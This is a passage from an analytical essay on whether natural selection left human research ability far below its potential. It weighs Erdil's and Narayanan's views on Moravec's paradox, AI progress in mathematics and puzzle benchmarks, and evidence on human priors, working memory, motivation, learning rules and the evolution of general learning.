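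Evidence from other species is mixed too. Traits closely tied to fitness, such as fertility, usually have low heritability, which seems to support Erdil. But heritability is the genetic share of total variation, and chance and the environment cause a lot of the variation in fertility. Relative to their averages, traits closely tied to fitness often have more genetic variation than traits like body size.

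Erdil's example of metabolism also has a simpler explanation. Human muscle turns roughly a quarter of the energy it uses into work, so a tenfold improvement is physically impossible. The number of theorems a person can prove has no such limit.

Tenfold differences in research output could come from moderate differences in ordinary abilities rather than from genes for research ability. A successful project requires several steps, such as choosing a good problem, finding a method, noticing mistakes and writing up the result. If there are eight steps and one researcher is a third better than another at each, the advantages multiply, and their output will be (4/3)⁸, or about ten times, as high.

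Success also brings resources that lead to more success, a process sociologists call cumulative advantage. If two researchers start out equal but one's output grows 8 percent a year faster, thanks to better students and more funding, that researcher will be producing ten times as much as the other after 30 years. There is evidence that luck can start this process. In a Dutch grant programme, young scientists who scored just above the cutoff later received more than twice as much funding as those just below it, although the reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally.

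Erdil tries to allow for training by comparing people who have trained for the same time, but their training can still differ because some have better teachers. Unless we measure how much of the difference in research output is genetic, we can infer very little from it about past selection. The difference does show that the typical researcher achieves much less than a human brain can.

### Narayanan's objections

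In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it seems true only because AI researchers are interested in tasks that are easy for people and hard for computers, or the reverse. Nobody discusses judging the brightness of an image, because it is easy for both. Few serious researchers work on predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, which are hard for both.

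A small example shows how strong this effect could be. If 100 tasks are split evenly among the four combinations of easy and hard for people and for machines, the two kinds of difficulty are uncorrelated. Removing the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both leaves a perfect negative correlation among the rest.

This is a serious objection to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, which Erdil doesn't endorse. Erdil expects difficulty for people and difficulty for AI to generally go together, except where selection acted unusually strongly or weakly. That claim can be tested on tasks everyone already finds interesting, such as proving theorems and fixing pipes.

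Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked on tasks in tiny worlds with fixed rules, such as rearranging blocks, and failed elsewhere because they lacked common sense. Human reasoning may be recent, but it builds on abilities that animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and perhaps no system can learn it without them. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) describes a related view, that language models are unreliable because they learn complex abilities without the simple ones that underlie them. Infants understand some basic facts about the physical world very early. Based on tests adapted from child psychology, the paper reports that larger language models may still fail at similarly basic tasks, such as working out what a scene looks like from someone else's position.

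Narayanan suggests that machine reasoning may be limited by a lack of feedback or knowledge rather than by anything biological. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that quickly and accurately. In medicine, the limit may be how much anyone knows. People face the same limits, so on this view AI reasoning would not greatly surpass human reasoning in such fields. Narayanan thinks superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, but allows that a breakthrough in either reasoning or robotics could happen at any time.

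### The record to December 2026

Mathematics has since provided a clear test. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) in the obvious way takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81, and by 2024 mathematicians had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and in November it published another that no method can do better. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts this history and notes that several mathematicians found their own proofs of the October result. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, explains that result for other specialists.

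Maier explains that the November proof works by contradiction. If a faster method existed, it could be used to repeatedly compress a network that checks whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than any such network can be. The exponent itself has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, was proved the same month. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the company's AI model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it unreadable. The group that maintains Lean's mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof, according to Slashdot's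 *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

Robots are still poor at housework. In April 2026, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) observed that the most capable robot in a typical home was still a vacuum cleaner that bumps into furniture and regularly needs rescuing. No robot could make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Even Moravec had expected faster progress, predicting in 2000 that robots able to do almost any simple chore might exist by 2010.

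Driverless cars are an intermediate case. Driving relies on evolutionarily old skills for perceiving movement and distance, but the car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, which is much simpler than using a pair of hands. Driverless cars are already on the road, and Narayanan considers them much safer than human drivers, but they took a long time to develop. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago.

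Erdil's forecast has done well so far. AI was producing major results in mathematics before it could do the work of a plumber or even tidy a kitchen. It was also writing software and publishable prose by April 2026, as Erdil's list implied.

Narayanan's doubts about machine reasoning have held up less well. An AI system that solves problems that mathematicians could not solve for decades is reasoning at a superhuman level, at least in mathematics. It did not have to learn to walk or catch a ball first, which is evidence against the idea that abstract reasoning requires those abilities. A weaker form of the idea could still be true, because such systems learn from human writing and may have learned from it much of what people discovered through their senses.

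But his explanation of where machines succeed still seems sound. An AI system can use Lean to check immediately whether a proof is correct, just as it can use the rules of chess to determine who has won. Law and medicine have no comparable check, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that machines will succeed in those fields. He was also right that evolutionarily old skills can suddenly become easy for machines. Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until around 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips greatly improved it.

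### Evolution, data and checkable answers

The success of Erdil's forecast doesn't show that its evolutionary explanation is right. Mathematics has little history of selection, but it also has plenty of text to learn from and answers that a computer can check. Household robots need skills that are evolutionarily old and important to fitness, but they also have no training data on the scale of the web's text, and they learn slowly through physical trial and error. Someone who knew nothing about evolution could have made the same forecast by looking at the available data and whether answers can be checked. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires tasks for which they predict different results.

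| Task | Old and important to fitness? | Plentiful data? | Quick checks? | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | No | Yes | Yes | Settles famous open problems |
| Writing prose | No | Yes | No | Publishable |
| Recognising objects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good since the 2010s |
| Driving | Partly | Yes | Partly | In service on public roads |
| Cooking in a strange kitchen | Yes, for the handling | No | No | Not yet possible |
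| Reading lost scripts | No | No | No | Little progress |

Object recognition and reading lost scripts are the most useful cases, and both favour data over evolution as the explanation for how well machines do. Recognising objects is as old and as important to fitness as any skill, yet machines became good at it once they had millions of labelled pictures and fast enough chips. Reading lost scripts has no history of selection, so machines should beat people at it easily, but there is too little writing for them to learn from. Walking also favours data, since legged robots now cross rough ground after practising in simulations, where they can fall millions of times without damage and the software can detect every fall.

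Data explains computers' progress at prose better than checkable answers do, since no computer can check whether a paragraph is good. The timing of other advances gives the evolutionary account some support, because computers mastered chess well before they could reliably recognise a cat. But chess programs needed no large collection of data, and Narayanan attributes the delay in vision to the late use of graphics chips.

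Erdil forecast that AI would take over a task earlier if selection had done little for it and if AI could train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Both factors matter because when AI overtakes people depends on how good the machine is and how good people are. Data and quick checks help the machine improve. Selection made people good at tasks such as walking and grasping, mostly by giving them inductive biases that let them learn from little experience. A machine without those biases needs more data to catch up, and less data is available for physical skills.

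Jacob Schaal's *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) turns this account into scores for whole occupations, but the scores can't separate its parts either. Three AI models rated about 19,000 work tasks on four things: how much people differ in performance, how much data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and whether brains have better algorithms for the task. Management, engineering and science came out as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as least. These results closely match Erdil's forecast, but the models were applying Erdil's theory from written instructions, so a match was almost guaranteed.

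One of Schaal's results suggests that differences between people matter less than plentiful data. He compared his scores with an earlier index of which jobs language models could speed up. After controlling for several other indices, his score for plentiful data rose about four times as steeply with that index as his score for differences between people. AI models also helped produce the earlier index, so this result shows more about what such models rate as automatable than about what has actually happened.

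Better evidence would come from work that has no history of selection, little data and slow feedback, such as running a large company or choosing which scientific problems are worth years of effort. AI should overtake people at this work fairly early if it overtook them in mathematics mainly because evolution didn't select for mathematical ability, but much later if the main reason was data and quick checks. Erdil expects the shortage of data to be especially severe in management, and forecasts that AI will make managers more productive without replacing them.

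## Which parts of human learning are fitted to other tasks

A student learning group theory already has expectations about what the world contains, a working memory that holds only a few things at once, and motives that compete with studying, all of which evolved. The student also has a learning rule, the process by which experience changes the connections between neurons. Natural selection may have fitted some of these parts closely to ancestral life and others hardly at all. This difference matters for AI because a developer can change one part without changing the others.

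### Built-in expectations

Babies look longer at events that surprise them, which lets psychologists work out what they expect long before they can speak. At about two months they already seem to expect an object to move as one connected whole. The theory of core knowledge holds that people are born with a few sets of expectations of this kind. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, lists four:

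- Objects persist, hold together and affect each other only by contact.
- Agents have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Small collections have a number, which can be compared with others or added to them.
- Space has distances and directions, and things can be inside or outside one another.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that these expectations let people learn some things very quickly, since a learner must assume something about data to learn anything from it. But the same expectations limit what people learn well. People quickly find a close to optimal answer when looking for the shortest route through a small set of points, but when looking for the longest route, they do worse than the simple method of always going to the farthest remaining point. They are also very good at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and effectively helpless in four dimensions.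 The versions of each problem are mathematically similar, but only the one people do best on resembles anything our ancestors had to do.

Mathematicians work in four or more dimensions by using algebra where intuition fails, so these limits slow people down without stopping them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* attributes to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk the stronger claim that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. The paper responds that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. These practical limits matter more for headroom than what a brain could learn in principle, because headroom depends on how much time and data a learner needs.

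In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on what they already expect. They built a simple game where the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then made several versions with different graphics or controls but the same layout, reward and shortest route. For each version, they recruited 120 people online, told them nothing about the goal, and gave them up to 30 minutes.

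| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Dangerous things look pleasant, and useful ones dangerous | 6.1 minutes |
| Background as above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
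| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues hidden at once | 20 minutes |

The time rose to about 3 minutes when the researchers turned the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys. With every visual cue hidden, players moved almost at random and died about 40 times on average, compared with three in the original game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If mostly slower players gave up, 20 minutes is an underestimate.

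Dubey and colleagues tested whether the altered games were simply harder to see by training an artificial agent on smaller versions of several of them. When they hid what the objects were, where they were or what they could support, the agent took about as long as it had on the unaltered games. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network is built to treat similar patterns as similar things.

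These results show that people learn a new game quickly because of what they already know, but much of that knowledge, such as the fact that keys open doors, doesn't come from evolution. Dubey and colleagues point out that the expectations that mattered most in the game also appear earliest in infancy. This suggests that the most useful expectations are the most basic. However, expectations that appear early aren't necessarily inborn, and two rankings of four expectations would match by chance one time in 24.

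In another game, the same expectations lowered players' scores. The screen showed a robot and a princess, and more rewards were hidden in the empty space. All the players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The assumptions built into human learning suit some kinds of research better than others. *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?* (George, 2017) suggests that evolution found assumptions that work well for learning in this world, which is the same world that scientists study. Expecting objects to be solid and lasting does an engineer little harm. Someone studying quantum mechanics or high-dimensional geometry has to work against those expectations, and a machine could start with ones better suited to these subjects.

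### Working memory and speed

Most adults can keep only about four unrelated items in mind at once, according to a 2001 review by the psychologist Nelson Cowan. The older figure of seven was higher partly because people used tricks such as silent repetition. Practice helps mainly by letting people fit more into each item. A chess master can remember a castled king and its pawns as one unit, but loses most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Researchers get around the limit by writing things down, but notes don't help much when the difficulty is seeing how six conditions interact.

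People also process information slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a key slightly harder doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. A record-holder who memorised a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. The figure of 10 is rough, since Zheng and Meister's table gives rates for reading and speech that are three or four times higher, but even those rates are far below the 1.6 billion bits a second that the colour-sensing cells of one eye can transmit.

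This limit is evidence of what selection rewarded only if physics didn't set it. The bottleneck seems to lie wherever the brain settles on one thing to do. Slow fingers aren't the cause, because speaking is hardly faster than typing by this measure, and the Rubik's cube champion took in information about as fast as he acted on it. The brain doesn't lack total capacity either, since a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second. An animal has one body and can go in only one direction at a time, so a second line of deliberate thought might have been little use.

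The physical explanation has some support too. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* models neurons as signalling by how fast they fire, so information takes time to build up whatever the task. The model produces several well-known patterns in people's reaction times, which shows that this kind of signalling could cause them but doesn't rule out other contributors. Monkeys have a working-memory limit much like ours, so the limit is probably older than any human way of life. That would fit a physical constraint, but it would also fit a long history in which no primate gained much from holding a fifth item in memory.

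*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the figure of 10 bits a second for deliberate thought but dispute it for the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the neurons in the nervous system. If they are right, the brain is fast at keeping a runner upright on rough ground and slow at algebra. That would make the mismatch more plausible, because the brain would be fast at the tasks for which our ancestors needed speed.

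But bits per second don't measure the quality of thought. A chess player may take three minutes to choose among 30 legal moves, a choice worth about 5 bits, which works out to 0.03 bits a second. That is far below the supposed limit, and the player would not improve by moving faster. Slow intake is a more serious handicap for research. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for four hours a day reads about 880 million words in 40 years, a small fraction of the text used to train a language model.

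Developers can change a machine's memory far more easily than anyone can change a person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes such a change, tested on a set of puzzle games. Without altering the model itself, the company let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning from one step to the next and condense older material when the record grew long. The model's score tripled, and it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

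AI can make a gain like this regardless of what caused the limit in humans. The gain counts as objective mismatch only to the extent that more memory would have helped a researcher but not a forager. Some of it also comes from extra computation rather than better software.

### Motives and attention

Natural selection shaped people's motives according to their effect on fitness, so the mismatch is easiest to see here. Most people, scientists included, care more about their children, friends and reputation than about any theorem. A 40-hour week takes up about a third of a researcher's waking time. A researcher who cared about nothing else could work at most 2.8 times as many hours, and would probably do worse work in many of them.

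Curiosity looks like the motive best suited to research. Dubey and colleagues found that a standard learning method and an exhaustive search were both far from finishing even a small game after 10 million steps, because the only reward came at the end. They had to use an agent with artificial curiosity, which gave it extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict. Research also offers few rewards along the way, so a designer might well want to keep this motive. But human curiosity may be directed mostly at social life. When Dunbar and colleagues listened to conversations in public places, they found that people spent about two-thirds of their talking time on social matters, though this is weak evidence of what people think about at work.

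Boredom may steer people towards information they can use. In *A reduced perception of sensory information is linked with elevated boredom*, people found a stimulus more boring the less information they perceived in it. The paper draws on theories in which a setting can be boring because it is too simple or because it is too complex to make sense of. A hard proof may be incomprehensible for months, and on this account boredom would push people to give up just when they need to persist. It would also push them to abandon dead ends, and the experiments were too short to show which effect is larger over a career. A developer can set a machine's persistence directly, although a machine that never gives up could waste a lot of computation.

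The desire for status also both harms and helps research. It encourages researchers to publish striking results whether or not they are solid. In 2015, a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies and got statistically significant results in only 36 percent, compared with 97 percent of the originals. Small samples and honest error explain some of that. But the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists who want credit may divide the work better than scientists who care only about truth. If everyone joined the most promising project, nobody would try the second most promising, but someone who wants to be first has a reason to choose the less crowded one. Kitcher's argument is theoretical, and a laboratory with 1,000 AI systems could simply assign them to different projects.

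In their argumentative theory of 2011, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge whether to believe others' arguments. A persuader needs reasons for only one side, so we would expect people to be biased and lazy when they defend their own views and more demanding when they judge someone else's.

In an experiment by Mercier and others, people gave reasons for their answers to logic problems. Later they judged reasons presented as another person's, some of which were their own. More than half of those who did not recognize their own argument rejected it.

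Group experiments also fit the theory. In a well-known puzzle, people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". In one study, 9 percent of people working alone solved a version of the puzzle, compared with about three-quarters of groups of five or six. At that rate, only about 40 percent of the groups would have included anyone who could solve it alone, so discussion must have produced new solutions rather than just spreading existing ones.

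Critics reply that looking for evidence that supports a hypothesis is often an efficient way to test it, so the bias need not have evolved for arguing. The group results would also make sense if reasoning evolved to solve problems and other people help by catching mistakes. People can also reason very well alone. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years and told almost no one, although a referee found the gap in his first proof.

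There is good evidence that people judge their own arguments too kindly, whatever the reason they evolved to do so. This probably harms research less than the experiments suggest, because seminars and referees provide the missing criticism. But they do so slowly, and a developer could pair one AI system with a second used only to find the first one's mistakes.

### Data for language and for unfamiliar puzzles

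The learning rule is the hardest part to observe, so researchers usually measure how much experience a learner needs. If natural selection had fitted the human learning rule to ancestral tasks, people's advantage over AI should be larger for language, which is old, than for puzzles unlike anything they have met.

Children learn language from far fewer words than large language models do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 27 trillion words, which is about 270,000 times as many. But Qwen3 also had to learn 119 languages and dialects and much of what people have written on other subjects. Small models trained on 100 million words already judge many points of English grammar correctly, so the gap for grammar alone must be far smaller.

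Children also learn from what they see, but vision can't make up the difference in data between them and language models, since blind children learn to talk at close to the usual age. The optic nerve carries roughly 10 million bits a second, which comes to about 70 terabytes over the 16,000 hours or so that a child is awake before the age of four, compared with about 140 terabytes for Qwen3's text. Most of the visual data is repetition. Zheng and Meister discuss an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their brains partly adapted to them. Even a kitten that learned perfectly that lines lay within a 40-degree range, instead of anywhere in 180 degrees, would have gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

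The best measurements for unfamiliar puzzles come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of coloured squares and accepts a few simple actions. Players get no instructions and must work out the goal themselves. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games were designed to use only core knowledge, such as objects, simple physics and agents with goals, and to leave out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are also new to the game.

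The human figures come from 486 members of the public. According to *VISTA* (2026), ten people tried each game, and the organisers kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The often-quoted human score of 100 percent therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that everyone did. The target number of actions for each level is the median among those who completed it.

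When the games came out, the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model reached 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning between moves, and 62.7 percent when it could keep only the notes it chose to write. At its highest effort setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to still distinguish people from AI even after AI could finish the games. Its *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent in November, with models from Google and Anthropic above 97.

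The language and puzzle results match what a mismatch in the learning rule would predict, but the data is counted from different starting points. People seem to need 270,000 times less data than models for language, counting everything from the start of learning. They seem to need twice as much for the puzzles, counting only from the first move. The puzzle count leaves out all of GPT-6's earlier training, which did some of what evolution and childhood did for the human players.

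Most of the contrast disappears if the count starts after training in both cases. In 2024, Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 a grammar, a word list and some example sentences of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

People are far ahead on games too if the count starts at zero for both people and machines. Before their main experiment, Dubey and colleagues tried a simpler game that people finished in about 3,000 actions. The artificial agent, which began with no knowledge of the world, took about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. When the researchers redrew the game so that the pictures gave no clues, people needed 6,500 actions and the agent still needed 4 million. This change roughly halved people's advantage, although their learning rule was the same. They still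 knew about gravity, arrow keys and that games have goals, so the rest of the gap may not come from the rule either.

Earlier practice on similar puzzles makes the comparison harder still. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that leading models had trained on huge numbers of puzzles resembling those in the two previous versions of the test. Gemini 3 used the test's mapping of numbers to colours while solving one puzzle, although nobody had given it that mapping. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde avoided this problem by training a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles. The network solved 44 percent of the original set but 7 percent of the harder second set.

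A program with good built-in expectations can do better than that on the second set without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) presents one that searches for short rules using hand-made detectors based on core knowledge. It solved 13 percent of the public puzzles for less than a hundredth of a cent each. Fast learning can evidently come from what a learner assumes at the start, so we can't tell how good its learning rule is from the number of examples it needs.

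### Why the learning rule may be the same for every subject

The rule behind most current AI, gradient descent, shows why a learning rule might not depend on what is learned. After each batch of examples, the computer changes every connection strength w by

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

where L measures the network's error, ∂L/∂w is how much the error would grow if w increased slightly, and η sets the size of the step. Nothing in the formula refers to grammar, chess or proteins. The subject enters only through the examples and the measure of error, and developers use variants of this rule for all three.

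Neuroscientists don't know what rule the brain uses to learn. If the rule works the same way for every subject, selection for learning about fruit and rivals would have improved it for algebra too. A forager who could learn which berries are poisonous from half as many mistakes would have been more likely to survive, and the same improvement would then halve the number of examples a student needs to learn algebra.

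Bostrom and Sandberg advised asking how a proposed improvement would have reduced fitness. This question has plausible answers for the parts of the learner other than its learning rule. An intuition for four dimensions would have been useless to a hunter, extra working memory might have taken energy for little return, and someone indifferent to other people's opinions would have had few allies. It is much harder to explain why a forager would have been worse off with a learning rule that extracts more from each experience, unless the rule itself took more energy or tissue.

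Some evidence suggests that selection adjusted the learning rule to particular subjects. In a 1966 experiment, rats drank sweetened water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that later fell ill avoided the sweet taste but not the light and noise, while rats that received electric shocks did the opposite. The rats readily learned only the connections that make sense in nature. But this could be a built-in expectation acting on an ordinary learning rule, and Chollet admits that the boundary between knowledge and learning strategy is blurred.

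The effect of age on learning is a clearer case. People who start learning a second language as adults seldom master its grammar as fully as those who start young, and one explanation is that the brain becomes less changeable as it matures. This protects skills an adult already relies on, which would have suited a forager whose world changed little. A mathematician entering a new field at 50 might prefer a child's flexibility. An AI developer can choose how the learning rate η changes during training.

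The brain's learning rule could still be poor for other reasons. Gradient descent requires calculating how much each connection, however deep in the network, contributed to the final error, and neuroscientists doubt that neurons can send that information back accurately. If they can't, machines may have a better rule than any brain, but the cause would be the limits of living tissue, which would also have made our ancestors less efficient at learning about fruit.

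## The case that selection rewarded general learning

Jacobs expects people to be bad at mathematics because it never helped anyone survive. Alfred Russel Wallace, the naturalist who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, started from much the same premise in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), but he thought people reasoned far better than natural selection could have made them. The reply he got was that the abilities foragers used to find food must have been fairly general if they also made Newton's work possible. That reply is still the basis for arguing that the mismatch does little harm.

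### Mathematical ability before mathematics

Wallace believed that selection never improves a species beyond what it needs. He thought foragers needed a brain only slightly better than an ape's, yet their brains were almost as large as a philosopher's. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution.

Wallace later made the same case about mathematics in *Darwinism Applied to Man* (1889). He argued that if early people lacked mathematical ability, it must have appeared within a few centuries, although mathematicians had no advantage in the struggle for existence. He pointed out, for example, that mathematicians did not help the Greeks hold off the Persians. If early people had the ability but never used it, selection could not have built it.

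Wallace also argued from differences between people. He estimated that traits that matter to survival vary by only about a fifth or a sixth on either side of the average. But he thought that fewer than one person in a hundred had real mathematical ability, and that a first-class mathematician had a hundred or even a thousand times as much of it as an ordinary person. Erdil's modern argument about tenfold differences between mathematicians is similar. Wallace had no scale of mathematical ability that would make "a hundred times" meaningful, and he ignored training.

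His evidence about other societies was worse, because he treated travellers' reports of how many number words a people had as a measure of what they could learn. He knew of a counterexample in music, where military bands in the colonies, after European training, played modern European music well. He took this as a sign that the ability had been latent.

The American philosopher Chauncey Wright, in *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870), replied that whatever foragers could do beyond their needs might be incidental to abilities they did need. He compared this to the many animals that feed by suction, which nobody supposes have a special faculty waiting for the invention of the pump. The needed ability he mainly had in mind was language. To use a word, a speaker has to turn attention back from a thing to the sign for it, which reverses the usual order of association. Wright suspected that even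 the simplest speech takes more brain power than anything else an animal does, and that abstract reasoning goes only a step further. On his account, a philosopher mostly uses the same faculties as a forager, but more persistently, and inherits more knowledge from other people.

Wright's answer makes mathematical ability a by-product, which resolves Wallace's dilemma because early people could have used the same ability every day for other things. But it doesn't show how much ability arose as a by-product, since it would fit equally well with a species that could barely do long division.

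Language may also be the wrong explanation for advanced mathematical ability. In 2016 Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians while they judged whether advanced statements were true. The active regions mostly also respond to number and space, and they hardly overlapped with language regions. The mathematicians were adults with years of practice, so language could still have mattered while they were learning.

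### When learning beats instinct

An animal whose world never changes doesn't need to learn, because it can inherit the right response. Learning doesn't help when the world changes from minute to minute either, because experience is out of date before the animal can act on it. The biologist David Stephens combined these points in 1991. He concluded that learning is most useful where conditions change between generations but stay regular within one, according to the summary in *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994).

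Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, separated the kinds of change that matter. A simple version of the idea needs only two probabilities. Let b be how often the most reliable fixed choice turns out to be right, and r how often a choice guided by experience is right. If a right choice is worth V and the ability to learn costs c, learning pays when

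(r − b)V > c

Suppose V is 10, c is 1 and experience is right 80 percent of the time. If always choosing oranges would be right 60 percent of the time, learning adds 2 units of fitness and c takes away 1, so selection favours learning. If oranges were right 90 percent of the time, a learner would do worse than a fly that always chose oranges, even though experience was just as reliable as before. Dunlap and Stephens tested their model by breeding fruit flies for 30 generations under different patterns of change, and found that some patterns favoured learning while others selected against it.

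Real animals usually combine learned and inborn responses. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, asked whether learning could evolve even where the same choice is always best. It might, partly because an inborn preference takes many generations to evolve, and learners can do well in the meantime. Learning can then slow the evolution of the inborn preference, since animals that learn the right choice survive without it. In other conditions learning speeds that evolution up, and their fly experiments showed both effects.

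These models explain why an animal should learn something, but a general learner has to learn many kinds of thing. The evidence from flies on this point is mixed. In an experiment published in 2014 and described in *Origins of Knowledge*, Dunlap and Stephens paired the bitter chemical quinine with colours or odours and varied how reliable each pairing was. After 40 generations, flies whose ancestors had experienced reliable odours but unreliable colours were better at learning about odours and worse at learning about colours. Selection had given them a bias like that of the rats that associated their sickness with a taste but not with the light and noise.

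Kawecki's selected flies, in contrast, also learned better in a task with shaken tubes, for which they had not been selected. Flies in the 2014 experiment lost offspring if they trusted the wrong kind of cue, whereas Kawecki's experiment didn't penalise flies for being good at other kinds of learning. An improvement can apparently spread to other tasks until some environment makes it harmful.

*Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) offers a way to reconcile both results. It treats animals as sharing the same basic learning mechanisms and attributes many of the differences between them to the settings of those mechanisms, such as how quickly a memory strengthens and fades. If that is right, most of the mechanism would also work for learning algebra, and the mismatch would be in the settings.

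Flexible settings would have helped humans because they kept moving. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) reports that people left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago and reached the latitude of Moscow by 40,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. A bias towards the plants and animals of a tropical savannah would have been little use on a treeless steppe. But all these places had solid objects, animals with goals and other people, so moving wouldn't have weakened expectations about those.

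### The cognitive niche

In 1987 the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that human ancestors made their living by reasoning. The psychologist Steven Pinker builds on their idea in *The cognitive niche* (2010) to answer Wallace. Nearly everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Most predators and grazers overcome those defences by evolving better teeth or livers, which takes many generations. People can invent a trap or a way to soak out a poison within a lifetime, and the species they eat can't evolve fast enough to keep up.

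Pinker's best illustration is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They smoked it with crust from old termite nests, which burns slowly and gives off heavy smoke, then sealed the other entrances where smoke came out. They dug several holes in the wrong place. Then one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while others listened at the surface for the knot. He laid the vine on the ground along the burrow's path to show where the animal was, and their next hole reached it.

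Pinker points out that this took knowledge of animals, materials and geometry, some of it inherited and some improvised. Hunting also takes a long time to learn. In data on hunter-gatherers, men eat more than they produce until they are 18, and their output doesn't peak until 32, well after most men stop growing.

Pinker uses what he calls metaphorical abstraction to explain how abilities that evolved for tasks like hunting can also support algebra. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, and also that a light went from green to red and that a meeting went from three to four. A variable that changes value is logically similar to an object that changes position. People likewise talk about forcing a door open and forcing a person to leave, and both imply that the change would not have happened without the force. Variables and causes are the basic elements of science,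 so a mind that can apply its understanding of space and force to other subjects, and combine the results, has much of what science requires.

The way people talk is weak evidence by itself, since speakers might use old metaphors without thinking about space. But Pinker also cites experiments in which simple spatial tasks interfered with people's thinking about time and possession. And small children make mistakes they can't have copied from adults, such as asking for reading "behind the dinner" when they mean after dinner.

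His theory also predicts that selection acted on many genes for intelligence and language, and he cited *FOXP2*, a gene involved in speech, as an early success. A 2018 study of a more varied set of human genomes found no sign of the recent selection on *FOXP2* that geneticists had reported. A result about one gene doesn't refute the prediction, but the prediction now has less support than it seemed to have in 2010.

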